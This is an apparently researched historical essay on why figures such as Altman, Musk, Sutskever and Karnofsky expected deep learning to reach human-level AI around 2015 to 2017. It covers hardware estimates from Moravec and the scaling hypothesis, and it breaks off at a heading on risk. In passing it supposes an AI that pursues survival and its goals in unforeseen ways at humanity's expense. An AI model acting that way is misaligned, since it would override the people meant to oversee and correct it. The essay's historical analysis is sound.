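In early 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and had no AI laboratory of his own. He began his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) by calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely but would probably not kill everyone.

Like the Singularity Institute, Altman expected the danger to come from indifference, since most goals could make use of resources that people need. The machine would not have to be evil, just as people don't need to hate bacteria to wash them off their hands. He expected that someone would eventually give a program the goal of surviving and reproducing, but he thought survival would help a program achieve many other goals even if nobody gave it that one. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory,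 he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. Much of this was already in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Altman recommended and which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) described as a best-seller.

Altman was much vaguer about capability. He wrote that self-improvement could make progress suddenly speed up, so it was hard to have a strong opinion about whether superhuman machines were ten years away or a hundred. In the second post, he called such machines "probably still decades away" (*Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, which reprints both posts).

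Altman mentioned neural networks only in a footnote to the second post. He wrote there that they and reinforcement learning had done better than he expected, at captioning photographs of complex scenes and at playing unfamiliar video games from the screen, and that he was surprised most people were so unimpressed. He considered learning from unlabelled data a weak point, and probably a critical one. In the main text of the first post, however, he had written that the field had made little progress in 40 years on learning or creativity, while basic search with a lot of computing power had worked better than expected. He still thought human intelligence might emerge from a small number of algorithms running on enough hardware. If so, researchers could be "one algorithm away", or they could be completely off track.

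The same footnote includes figures for estimating when the hardware would be ready. Altman assumed that a brain has 100 trillion synapses and that a neuron fires about five times a second. He left the multiplication to the reader:

10¹⁴ synapses × 5 signals per second = 5 × 10¹⁴ signals per second

If a computer can imitate each signal with one operation, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, at 10¹⁵ operations a second, was already fast enough. One operation per signal may be far too few, and Altman also asked about memory, but on these figures speed was not the main obstacle. The date would then depend on when someone found the right algorithm, as it did for Legg. Altman therefore clearly meets the test on risk, but only narrowly meets it on capability.

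Most of the second post is a proposal for regulation. Altman wanted governments to:

- look for groups that seemed to be training a very capable machine or getting help from one, and have companies demonstrate their systems periodically;
- impose safeguards beyond a certain point, such as computers with no network connection, human approval for each round of self-improvement and outside review of the code;
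- require the first superhuman machine to do no harm to humanity, to watch for others like it and otherwise to leave the world alone;
- fund groups that followed the rules, especially for safety research.

He admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules into a machine and doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors. He thought superhuman machines might solve many of humanity's serious problems, but he said this was "not the default case".

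In a conference interview that June, Altman said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) quotes the interview from Business Insider. The line sounds like a joke, so it deserves less weight than the posts. But in the same interview he said that if he were president, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

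### Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was the most famous person to warn about AI in 2014. That October, he compared developing it to summoning a demon. *Superintelligence FAQ* also quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat". He mentioned neither neural networks nor a date in either remark, so on his public warnings alone he would meet only the existential-risk half of the test.

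The other half of the evidence comes from Musk's private emails. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and others, and Musk later sued it. OpenAI published some of his emails in March 2024. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that they showed he had endorsed its fundraising. More emails came out through the lawsuit and a second OpenAI post, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The trial in April 2026 added exhibits, which The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists.

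These emails are good evidence of what people wrote at the time. But each side had reasons to publish some messages and not others, so the absence of an email on a subject proves very little.

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and put it in the hands of individuals, which seemed safest to him. Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

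In his blog posts, Altman had asked governments to act first, but a few months later, in June, he suggested delaying a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way. His argument has a gap. Even if nobody can stop AGI, a second well-funded competitor might make the race to build it faster and less careful, and he did not address that possibility in either email.

Musk's motives are clearest in the 2026 exhibits. In November 2015 he wrote to Altman that if he really believed AI was potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat", he should act on it, even if that left less time for Tesla and SpaceX. He suggested naming the laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's plan to control AI alone. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because if it won, one mind would rule the world.

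Musk therefore feared both a machine that nobody controls and a machine that one person controls. In the emails about OpenAI he wrote more often about one person's control. The plan to distribute AI widely addresses that fear much better than the other, because if a machine is likely to escape its owner's control, giving one to everybody increases the danger.

OpenAI's founders planned safeguards against dangerous technology. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, that would serve as a "second key" before anyone released something dangerous. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent for any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Very little of this appears in the opening paragraphs he and Musk drafted for the launch announcement. They wrote about benefiting humanity as a whole and keeping AI out of the hands of a few,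 but didn't mention extinction. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented researchers.

On 19 February 2016, Musk wrote that linking a large number of deep networks sounded like the right approach, or at least a key part of it, and that he was surprised by how long researchers were taking to get machines to learn concepts. He thought DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years was probably above 10%, though perhaps not above 50%. These figures are rough, because he did not define a deep mind and was trying to get his colleagues to hurry, but together with his warnings they are enough to show that he held both views.

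### Sutskever's emails

Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the AlexNet paper and became OpenAI's research director. His side of the correspondence is more technical, and his view of what was holding AI back changed a lot in a year and a half.

He replied to Musk's message the same day. He wrote that solving concepts would not be enough, because machines also had to learn without labels, transfer knowledge between tasks and keep learning over time, and they still handled language badly. He thought researchers could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, but nobody could tell. He considered large clusters of machines useful but less important than having the best people.

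By June 2017 he was telling Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He made the full argument on 12 July in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He had become convinced over the previous five years that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, were "right all along" and had only needed modern hardware. He listed several ideas that were still missing, including how to make a system curious and how to make it adapt to situations unlike its training, but he thought researchers would find the right algorithms once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days.

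Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. That would be a ten-thousandfold gain in four years, against about fourfold from a doubling every two years. He then gave dates:

1. By mid-2020, AI should have solved robotics completely, proved a long-standing unproven theorem and won programming competitions consistently, and there should be convincing chatbots.
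2. From about 2021, a single overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there was a real chance of waking up to AGI, given the right algorithm.
3. Researchers would find that algorithm after two to four more years of experiments at this scale, which means between about 2023 and 2025.

This is the boldest forecast in the emails, and Sutskever tied it to deep learning more directly than Altman or Musk did. It was also part of a request for money, which gave him a reason to make AGI seem close. In the same email he asked for OpenAI's cluster to grow from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and argued that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware. But he also had a reason not to exaggerate, because he was writing privately to a major funder who would see whether the near-term predictions came true.

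His views on risk are less well documented. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Slate Star Codex published a critical essay, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). It included a satirical history in which leaders prevent any one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building them. An unnamed correspondent wrote to Musk about the essay, and Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

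Sutskever answered on 2 January 2016. He restated, and did not dispute, the worry that if AI can improve itself very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits. He thought sharing everything was right for the moment because it helped with recruitment.

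In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman also told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they did not want a company structure in which Musk could become the dictator. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but they did not write that it would be permanent. In the earlier email, Sutskever accepted someone else's scenario as a reason to change policy without saying how likely or how deadly he thought it was. Whether Sutskever meets the test depends on how much a reader infers from that.

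### Karnofsky's 10%

Holden Karnofsky led the Open Philanthropy Project, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. In May 2016 he published a forecast that was much more cautious than Sutskever's, and he was much more open about its weaknesses.

Karnofsky forecast "transformative AI", which he defined as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In his more detailed definition, a system would qualify if it could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, without human help and at a similar cost. It would also qualify if it could do all the work of the scientists behind a technology that caused such a change. This target is easier to reach than AGI, because AGI would almost certainly meet it, but a system without many human abilities might meet it too.

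Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce at least 1%. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* gives the end of that period as 2036. Legg's distribution of December 2011 gave about a 90% chance of human-level AI by the same year. Karnofsky was clearly far less sure, though his figure was only a minimum and so does not strictly contradict Legg's.

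He gave little weight to trends in computing power or to surveys of experts, which he thought most people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with his technical advisers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and three other early-career researchers had been writing a list of core open problems in AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine.

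The list did not look especially long. Several of the problems might share a solution, many might be solved by extensions of deep learning, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky concluded that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for machines to outperform humans in many fields. When he combined the opinions of the people working on the list, the result was also 10% or more.

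Karnofsky himself raised the objection that his advisers were friends, early in their careers, and not a representative sample of researchers. He had also drawn on many conversations that nobody had written down, so readers could not check his reasoning, and he did not expect the post to convince them. People can list only the obstacles they have thought of, so a short list may mean that little remains to be done or that nobody has yet noticed the rest. Karnofsky accepted that there might be many more obstacles.

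He replied that the investigation could easily have gone the other way, because a longer and more varied list, or lower estimates from his advisers, would have lowered his own figure. He also showed that he was willing to give low numbers by putting the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. This is a fair defence against the charge that 10% was just a polite way of saying that he did not know, but it does not address concerns about his choice of advisers.

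In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky expected the effects of AI to be mostly good but described two dangers. Powerful people or terrorists might misuse it, with damage that he called nearly limitless and possibly permanent, and a highly capable system might pursue a badly specified goal until it caused a global catastrophe. He thought the overall likelihood of an accident on that scale was not high, because people would take precautions, but was high enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He added that people he had talked to disagreed widely about this and that he might change his mind within a year.

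Karnofsky therefore thought both halves of the joint claim were possibilities worth spending money on, though he expected neither. This is enough to meet the test. His example also shows that people could take the joint claim very seriously at odds of one in ten.

### The researchers behind the estimate

Amodei and Steinhardt are harder to judge than Karnofsky because much of their pre-2018 thinking about AGI appears in joint documents. The pooled 2016 estimate does not show what either of them would have said alone, since a group can reach 10% when every member says 10% or when one says 40% and the rest say 4%.

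Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Steinhardt a graduate student in computer science there, when they met Yudkowsky and Karnofsky in October 2013 to discuss MIRI's strategy. In the summary that MIRI published, Steinhardt argued that approaches built on logic were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI and that statistical methods could be very robust, which put him closer to machine learning than to MIRI's own research. Both men thought some of the catastrophes that worried Yudkowsky were implausible. They evidently took the general problem seriously, since in 2016 they co-wrote, with others, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how learning systems might cause accidents. This does not show that either man predicted extinction, so they meet the test only in part.

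Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote that paper, has a stronger claim, because in late 2016 he argued that people might build AGI from existing methods, which he called "prosaic" AI, before they knew how to make it safe. Karnofsky was already citing Christiano's blog posts as a source of useful technical problems. The writer Jacob Cannell argued at length for just the first view, that deep learning would lead to AGI, on LessWrong in 2015, on the grounds that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine.

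### How they were connected

Many of these people knew one another. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Karnofsky worked, had conversations with the Singularity Institute and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in 2011. Luke Muehlhauser was at the 2013 meeting as MIRI's director, and by 2016 he was studying AI timelines for Karnofsky. Altman thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and especially Amodei for reading drafts of his two posts.

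They also shared funders. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants, when MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had an annual budget of about $1 million. Karnofsky's organisation also funded these grants. According to an email among the trial exhibits, Altman said in September 2017 that Karnofsky disliked the idea of OpenAI becoming a for-profit company and might offer it more money if it stayed a nonprofit.

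Amodei advised Karnofsky on when AI might become transformative and commented on Altman's posts before they were published. The evidence may have persuaded Altman and Karnofsky, but some of their opinions probably came from Amodei, so their agreement with him means less than it would if they had formed their views independently.

Krueger seems to have been more independent. By his own account, he reached his view alone, from an online course and some arguments he had read on the internet. When he arrived in Montreal, he found that the deep learning researchers there had hardly thought about the question. But he knew of Legg by early 2015, when he recommended a series of LessWrong interviews to his colleagues and singled out Legg among the researchers interviewed.

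## Why did they expect deep learning to reach human level?

Sutskever's 2017 forecast, like Legg's before it, depended on how fast computers would improve. The best-known estimate of how much computing a brain does came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who did not think neural networks were the best design for a robot. He used it to predict when computers would match the brain, but people who expected deep learning to reach human level also needed reasons to believe that a network could learn what a brain learns. They found these in neuroscience, the mathematics of layered networks, DeepMind's game-playing programs, and the steady improvement of networks as they grew.

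### Moravec's estimate

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood fairly well what it does, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. It detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

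100 instructions × 10⁶ points × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If every cubic centimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina, the brain does

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

or 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec thought would match a human brain. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he asked when that much computing power would cost about $1,000. The computing power a fixed sum could buy was doubling every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

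AI programs in 1998 ran on computers with about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Computers would get there by about 2016 at the fastest of the three rates, 2024 at the middle rate and 2033 at the slowest. Moravec himself expected it in the 2020s.

He had made the calculation before, with different results. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his figures had changed:

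| Made in | Method | Operations per second | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Count the brain's switching operations | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | Scale up the retina by number of neurons | 10¹³ | Affordable computers, 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | Scale up the retina by volume | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computers, about 2030 |

The last two estimates differ by a factor of ten but give nearly the same date, because the price of computing had meanwhile started to fall faster.

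Readers' exchanges with Moravec about the 1998 article appeared as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual tissue, flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He estimated that the cortex has about 10⁸ columns, small groups of neurons that act as units, and that each connects to about 1% of the others, which makes 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the brain does 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

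Sandberg also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He took this as a sign that Moravec's estimate was too low, though his ratio implies it was too high. Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count because evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, and a large neuron with many connections may do the work of dozens of small ones.

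Moravec also tried to check his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were evenly matched. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check adds very little support for his estimate.

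Even a hundredfold error in the estimate would move the predicted date by only about seven years if computing power doubles annually, or about 13 if it doubles every two years, because a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings. In 2020, a review for Open Philanthropy gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. The reviewer put little weight on the retina method because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the reviewer thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. Moravec's figure falls within the review's range, near the bottom.

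### Hardware without a program

Moravec's teacher John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs. He joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec thought the history of the field supported him. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers had less and less money to spend on each machine. Their programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout, which he reckoned was roughly the brainpower of an insect. If he was right, thirty disappointing years were no evidence against AI, because nobody had tried it on adequate hardware. Once the power available to each program began to double every year after 1990, robots started driving long distances and programs started recognising speech.

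The economist Robin Hanson saw a problem with Moravec's examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where they thought the main thing programs lacked was knowledge about the world. If they were right, faster computers would bring progress in Moravec's examples but very little elsewhere.

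Hanson also asked whether funders should fire most AI researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers for the rest, since on Moravec's theory this would speed up progress. Moravec calculated the effect, assuming that each researcher starts with 100 MIPS, that AI needs 100 million MIPS, and that the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would then have enough computing power in year 20. With the same budget, ten researchers with a $10 million machine each would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because discoveries depend partly on luck, and more people trying means more chances of making them.

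This was a real concession, because it makes the date depend on how many experiments researchers still have to do, as well as on computer speed. Hanson replied that the model left out the number of experiments and the cost of each. Moravec had only a loose upper limit on the number. He estimated that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, and that engineers had already covered much of the same ground much faster.

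Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made the software objection again in 2011, against Kurzweil. *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a page by the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, summarises his argument. The software could come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045 because of a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the mind, the more complicated the next thing they have to learn becomes. AI Impacts found too little support in Allen's article to judge whether progress was that slow. Allen had given no measure of how far the field had come or had to go, and Moravec had none for software either.

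Katja Grace (2015) described two possibilities. The brain may use easy algorithmic ideas, in which case someone who gets enough hardware and tries for a while will build something about as good. Or having enough hardware to simulate a brain may be basically irrelevant. Moravec's calculation cannot show which is true. Deep learning mattered to this dispute because it was a candidate for such an easy idea.

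### The brain as a learning machine

Every side accepted that the brain is a physical system that thinks, but they disagreed about how much of its ability is inborn. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby described the mind as a "crowded zoo" of specialised programs, each evolved for its own problem, such as recognising faces or avoiding predators. If this is right, a general learning method will fall far short of human ability.

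In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argued that evolution supplies a learning procedure, a system of rewards, a rough plan of the brain's regions and a small library of simple circuits, and that a person learns practically everything else. He thought a machine would need the same few ingredients: some initial assumptions, a measure of success, and a general method for improving itself by that measure. The training data would then determine what it becomes, such as a visual system if it is trained on images or a speech recogniser if it is trained on speech.

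His best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs:

- In 2000, researchers reported on rewired ferrets like those in Legg's thesis. The hearing region, which now received signals from the eyes, developed the edge detectors typical of the visual region, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal.
- In 2009, a group showed that people can learn to use signals that a device delivers to the tongue. Blind people later used such a device for a primitive kind of sight.
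- In 2011, brain scans of blind people who find their way by clicking and listening for echoes showed that they process the echoes mostly in the "visual" cortex.

Cannell also argued that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections. A brain has about 100 trillion of them, and Moravec had put the human genome at only a few billion bits. That leaves tens of thousands of connections for every bit, so the genome has to rely on general rules, and learning must fill in the rest. But a short rule can produce a complicated structure, just as a short program can draw an elaborate pattern. The genome might still build specialised circuits this way, and Cannell admitted that this consideration was difficult to quantify.

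One reader replied that brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and even across species. Damage to one region can cause a very specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, and people often do not fully recover. Many mammals can do complicated things straight after birth. The reader suggested that general learning might be an inefficient fallback for when the specialised circuits fail. The reader added that there was no clear evidence that the brain uses anything like backpropagation, and that people had claimed before that whatever AI method was in fashion was how the brain works.

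Cannell called the rewiring evidence decisive, at least for the cortex. He pointed out that localised damage fits either theory, because a region that has learned to recognise faces loses the skill if it is destroyed. Animals with small brains and short lives have less time to learn, so it makes sense for them to rely more on inborn circuits. Many learning methods produce features like those in the cortex when given similar data, so perhaps it matters little whether the method is backpropagation.

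Calling the experiments decisive is too strong. They do refute the idea that each patch of sensory cortex has a fixed job, which is hard to explain if every region contains its own elaborate inborn program. But they only cover sight, hearing and touch, and don't test whether the same general process produces language or long-term planning, which an AGI would need. They also don't show what that process is, and in 2015 nobody knew whether deep learning was close to the one evolution had found.

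Cannell nevertheless forecast from this that AGI could arrive around the time researchers could train networks with about as many neurons and connections as a brain. A single graphics card could then handle about 10 million artificial neurons and 10 billion connections. A brain has 10,000 times as many of each, so matching it would take about 10,000 cards, if the work could be divided among them perfectly. He thought a large organisation could soon manage this. His argument was the same as Moravec's, but with a specific answer to where the program would come from.

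### Why learned features work

Neuroscience gave a reason to think that some kind of learning network is enough for human-level intelligence. In their 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton gave a more mathematical reason to think that deep networks in particular have an advantage because of how they represent information.

Suppose a network has to distinguish pictures by three yes-or-no features: whether the object is red, whether it has wheels and whether it is moving. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible cases. The network could use one unit for each case, or it could use one unit for each feature and represent each case by which of the three units are on. The second method is called a distributed representation. With n features, it can distinguish 2ⁿ cases using n units, while the first method needs 2ⁿ units, so for 20 features the second method needs 20 units and the first needs 1,048,576.

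Distributed networks also need fewer examples, which matters more than needing fewer units. Suppose a network has been trained on red cars, green cars and green buses, but never a red bus. A unit reserved for red buses would have learned nothing, but a distributed network can combine "red", learned from the cars, with "bus", learned from the green buses. This only helps if the world consists of parts that recombine. If each of the million cases had its own arbitrary answer, a network would have to learn every one separately, however it stored them.

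Layers are necessary because some answers depend on a combination of features and not simply on their sum. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. A single unit can't do this. If each feature alone is enough to push the weighted sum over a threshold, both together push it further over. But with one extra unit h in a layer between the features and the answer, it becomes easy:

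h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2h

The unit h switches on only when both features are present, and the output then subtracts it. As a result, y is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise. A real network learns units like h on its own during training.

They also had historical evidence that learning could replace hand design, some of it much older than the deep learning revival. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text used hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Moravec described how trainable programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared past 100 MIPS, and by 1998 the best ones learned everything from data. He thought programs at that scale had too many settings for programmers to adjust. Computer vision later shifted toward learning too. HMAX, a model of biological vision from the late 1990s,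 had ready-made edge detectors and learned only a little, whereas AlexNet learned its features from photographs.

Someone who had watched this happen in reading, speech and vision could reasonably expect it to happen in other areas. But these are all problems of perception, in which a program sorts an input into categories, and the same might not have happened with other kinds of problems. Cannell's critic also observed that deep learning had not got rid of hand design. Researchers no longer designed the features, but they still chose the arrangement of layers and many other settings for each task, and finding good ones was "a non-trivial learning problem on its own".

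### What the games proved

DeepMind's 2013 Atari program was important because it had to decide what to do as well as perceive, and one design could learn to do this in several different games. For people who shared Legg's definition of intelligence, this was a kind of direct evidence that image classifiers could not provide.

DeepMind's result was still quite weak evidence. It trained a separate network for each of the seven games, and none of the networks could play another's game. The system therefore met at most half of Legg's 2011 test, since it learned from raw perception but carried nothing over from one game to the next. All the games also had a screen, a short list of moves and a running score, which real life does not supply. Mnih and his colleagues thought the hardest games required long-term strategies.

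AlphaGo answered an objection that Włodzisław Duch, who ran a computational intelligence laboratory in Poland, had made to Moravec in 1998. Duch said that intelligence requires the right structure as well as speed. He thought this structure was fairly simple for chess and much more complex for Go. Deep Blue had won at chess by examining 200 million positions a second and scoring them with a formula that its makers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Nobody had managed to write a comparable formula for Go. DeepMind trained networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a search program used them to look ahead.

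AlphaGo's victory showed that a network could learn something that looks like a strong player's intuition, in a game where hand-written rules had failed. This was a larger step than faster calculation. But Go has exact rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can play against itself as many times as the computing budget allows. Very few problems outside games are like this. AlphaGo also needed a separate search method, so it does not show that a network alone is enough. The victory made it more plausible that a general learning method could be a component of AGI, but gave little indication of how many other components were missing.

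### The scaling hypothesis before 2018

The boldest argument, the scaling hypothesis, was that simple networks mainly needed more computing power and data to reach human level. Amodei and Sutskever are most closely associated with it, but much of the evidence for what they believed before 2018 comes from later interviews.

In 2023, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel how he came to the idea (Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*). After AlexNet he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, where his job was to make the best speech recognition system he could. He was new to the field and tried the simplest experiments. He added layers, trained for longer, and added new data while repeating the old data less. The results improved very consistently. At first he assumed this was specific to speech.

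Shortly before OpenAI started, Amodei met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that researchers should give a network good data and enough room, remove the obstacles and leave it alone. Between 2014 and 2017 he saw the same pattern in other areas, including the video game Dota and robotics. He thought that robotics, which many people regarded as a counterexample, merely lacked data, and that the pattern held within the data available.

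He wrote this up in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In Patel's second interview, *Dario Amodei*, from early 2026, he said that clever new techniques don't matter very much and that he thought he had listed seven things that do:

1. the amount of raw computing power;
2. the quantity of data;
3. the quality and breadth of the data;
4. how long the training lasts;
5. a goal for the training that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or winning a game;
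6. and 7. techniques that keep the numbers inside the network well-behaved, so that training does not break down.

The list is less crude than the name suggests, because it includes breadth of data and the choice of goal, which don't automatically follow from buying more computers. The document's date is uncertain. Amodei placed it in 2017, but he also said that GPT-1, the first large language model in OpenAI's series, had just come out when he wrote it, which would make it mid-2018. He also said that in 2019, when he first saw "the scaling", he considered it a 50/50 question. His experiments at Baidu make it likely that he held some form of the view by 2017, but probably with less confidence than the title now suggests.

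Sutskever's emails are better evidence because he wrote them at the time, and they describe a more moderate view, in which hardware helps researchers discover the algorithms that are still missing. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen distinguishes a strong version, in which ever larger networks develop sophisticated behaviour by themselves, from a weak one, in which researchers use large amounts of computing to find the right algorithms piece by piece. He attributes the strong version to OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind as of 2020, but Sutskever's emails from 2017 fit the weak version better.

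There was some published evidence on how error falls as data increases. Branwen cites a paper of 2001 by Michele Banko and Eric Brill as an early example of curves that cross, where the method that does best with a little data falls behind another when there is a lot. This matters for choosing a research programme, because a small experiment can then favour the wrong method. He also cites an early study of scaling from Baidu, which Joel Hestness and colleagues published in 2017. They found that error followed a power law in several different kinds of task:

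E = a · D^(−b)

Here E is the error, D is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that depend on the task. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by 10^(−b). Halving the error takes about ten times as much data if b is 0.3, and about a thousand times as much if b is 0.1.

Both sides could use this formula. It has no point at which more data stops reducing error, so a researcher who sees it hold over a wide range has some reason to expect that more data will keep helping. But each further improvement takes much more data, especially when b is small, and it is still an assumption that the same trend will continue. The formula also describes only the error on a particular task. It can't be used to work out how low the error must be before a translation program understands what it translates, or whether such a point exists. In 2017, people who expected AGI from scaling had to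 guess at this.

### Data, transfer and common sense

The technical case against them was strong, and they accepted much of it. Cannell's critic thought the most important difference between deep learning and people was the amount of data each needs. Good image recognition required a dataset the size of ImageNet, with about 1,200 training pictures for each category. Translation required millions of pairs of sentences and still fell short of human quality. The Atari program needed days of continuous play. People learn from far fewer examples and with little supervision, so the critic inferred that they start with much stronger built-in assumptions than a deep network.

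A defender could reply that a machine does not have to learn efficiently if data is easy to get. In 1998, Moravec had already imagined that large computers at a factory would learn from huge training sets and that the makers would copy the result into any number of robots. The machines would not each have to learn everything individually, as people do. This is a good answer for speech or translation, where examples are plentiful, but a poor one for rare or new situations, for which nobody has a large dataset. Handling new situations is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. Amodei still called the difference in efficiency a puzzle in 2026. He suggested that training a network does part of the job that evolution did for the brain, which gives inborn structure a bigger role than Cannell did.

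Poor transfer between tasks was an even more direct problem for the claim of generality. A network that had mastered one task usually had to start learning from scratch on the next, as the networks that played Atari games did. Sutskever had named transfer among the unsolved problems in his 2016 email to Musk. Nobody could tell whether better engineering would close such gaps or whether the whole method was wrong. Karnofsky's advisers were trying to answer much the same question with their list of open problems.

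The oldest objection was about common sense. Duch listed representing complex knowledge, time and space among the classical problems of AI, and doubted that faster computers with more memory would solve them. The Cyc project was trying to give machines common sense by building an enormous knowledge base. Moravec agreed that a machine would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but he thought most human understanding is unconscious, so programmers who tried to write it down would capture only a superficial part of it.

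If that is right, the knowledge has to come from learning, and Hanson's shortage of knowledge becomes a shortage of data. Text was an obvious source. In 2011, in a passage that Branwen quotes, Ronan Collobert and colleagues compared how well people and simple statistical programs predict the next character of English. The measure is bits per character, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the character. People needed between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, and a good statistical program needed 1.46. People do better because they know the language and the world, so Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could gain the same knowledge by closing the gap.

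The network that impressed Krueger in Hinton's course was an early attempt at this kind of prediction. But most of the improvement in prediction comes from learning spelling, grammar and which words tend to go together. Knowing that ice cream melts outside a freezer improves a network's average accuracy only very slightly, so a network could get better for a very long time without learning such facts, or might need more text than exists to learn them. The programs of 2017 still became incoherent after a few sentences, so nobody could tell from them whether networks would learn such facts this way.

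## Why did they expect it to endanger humanity?

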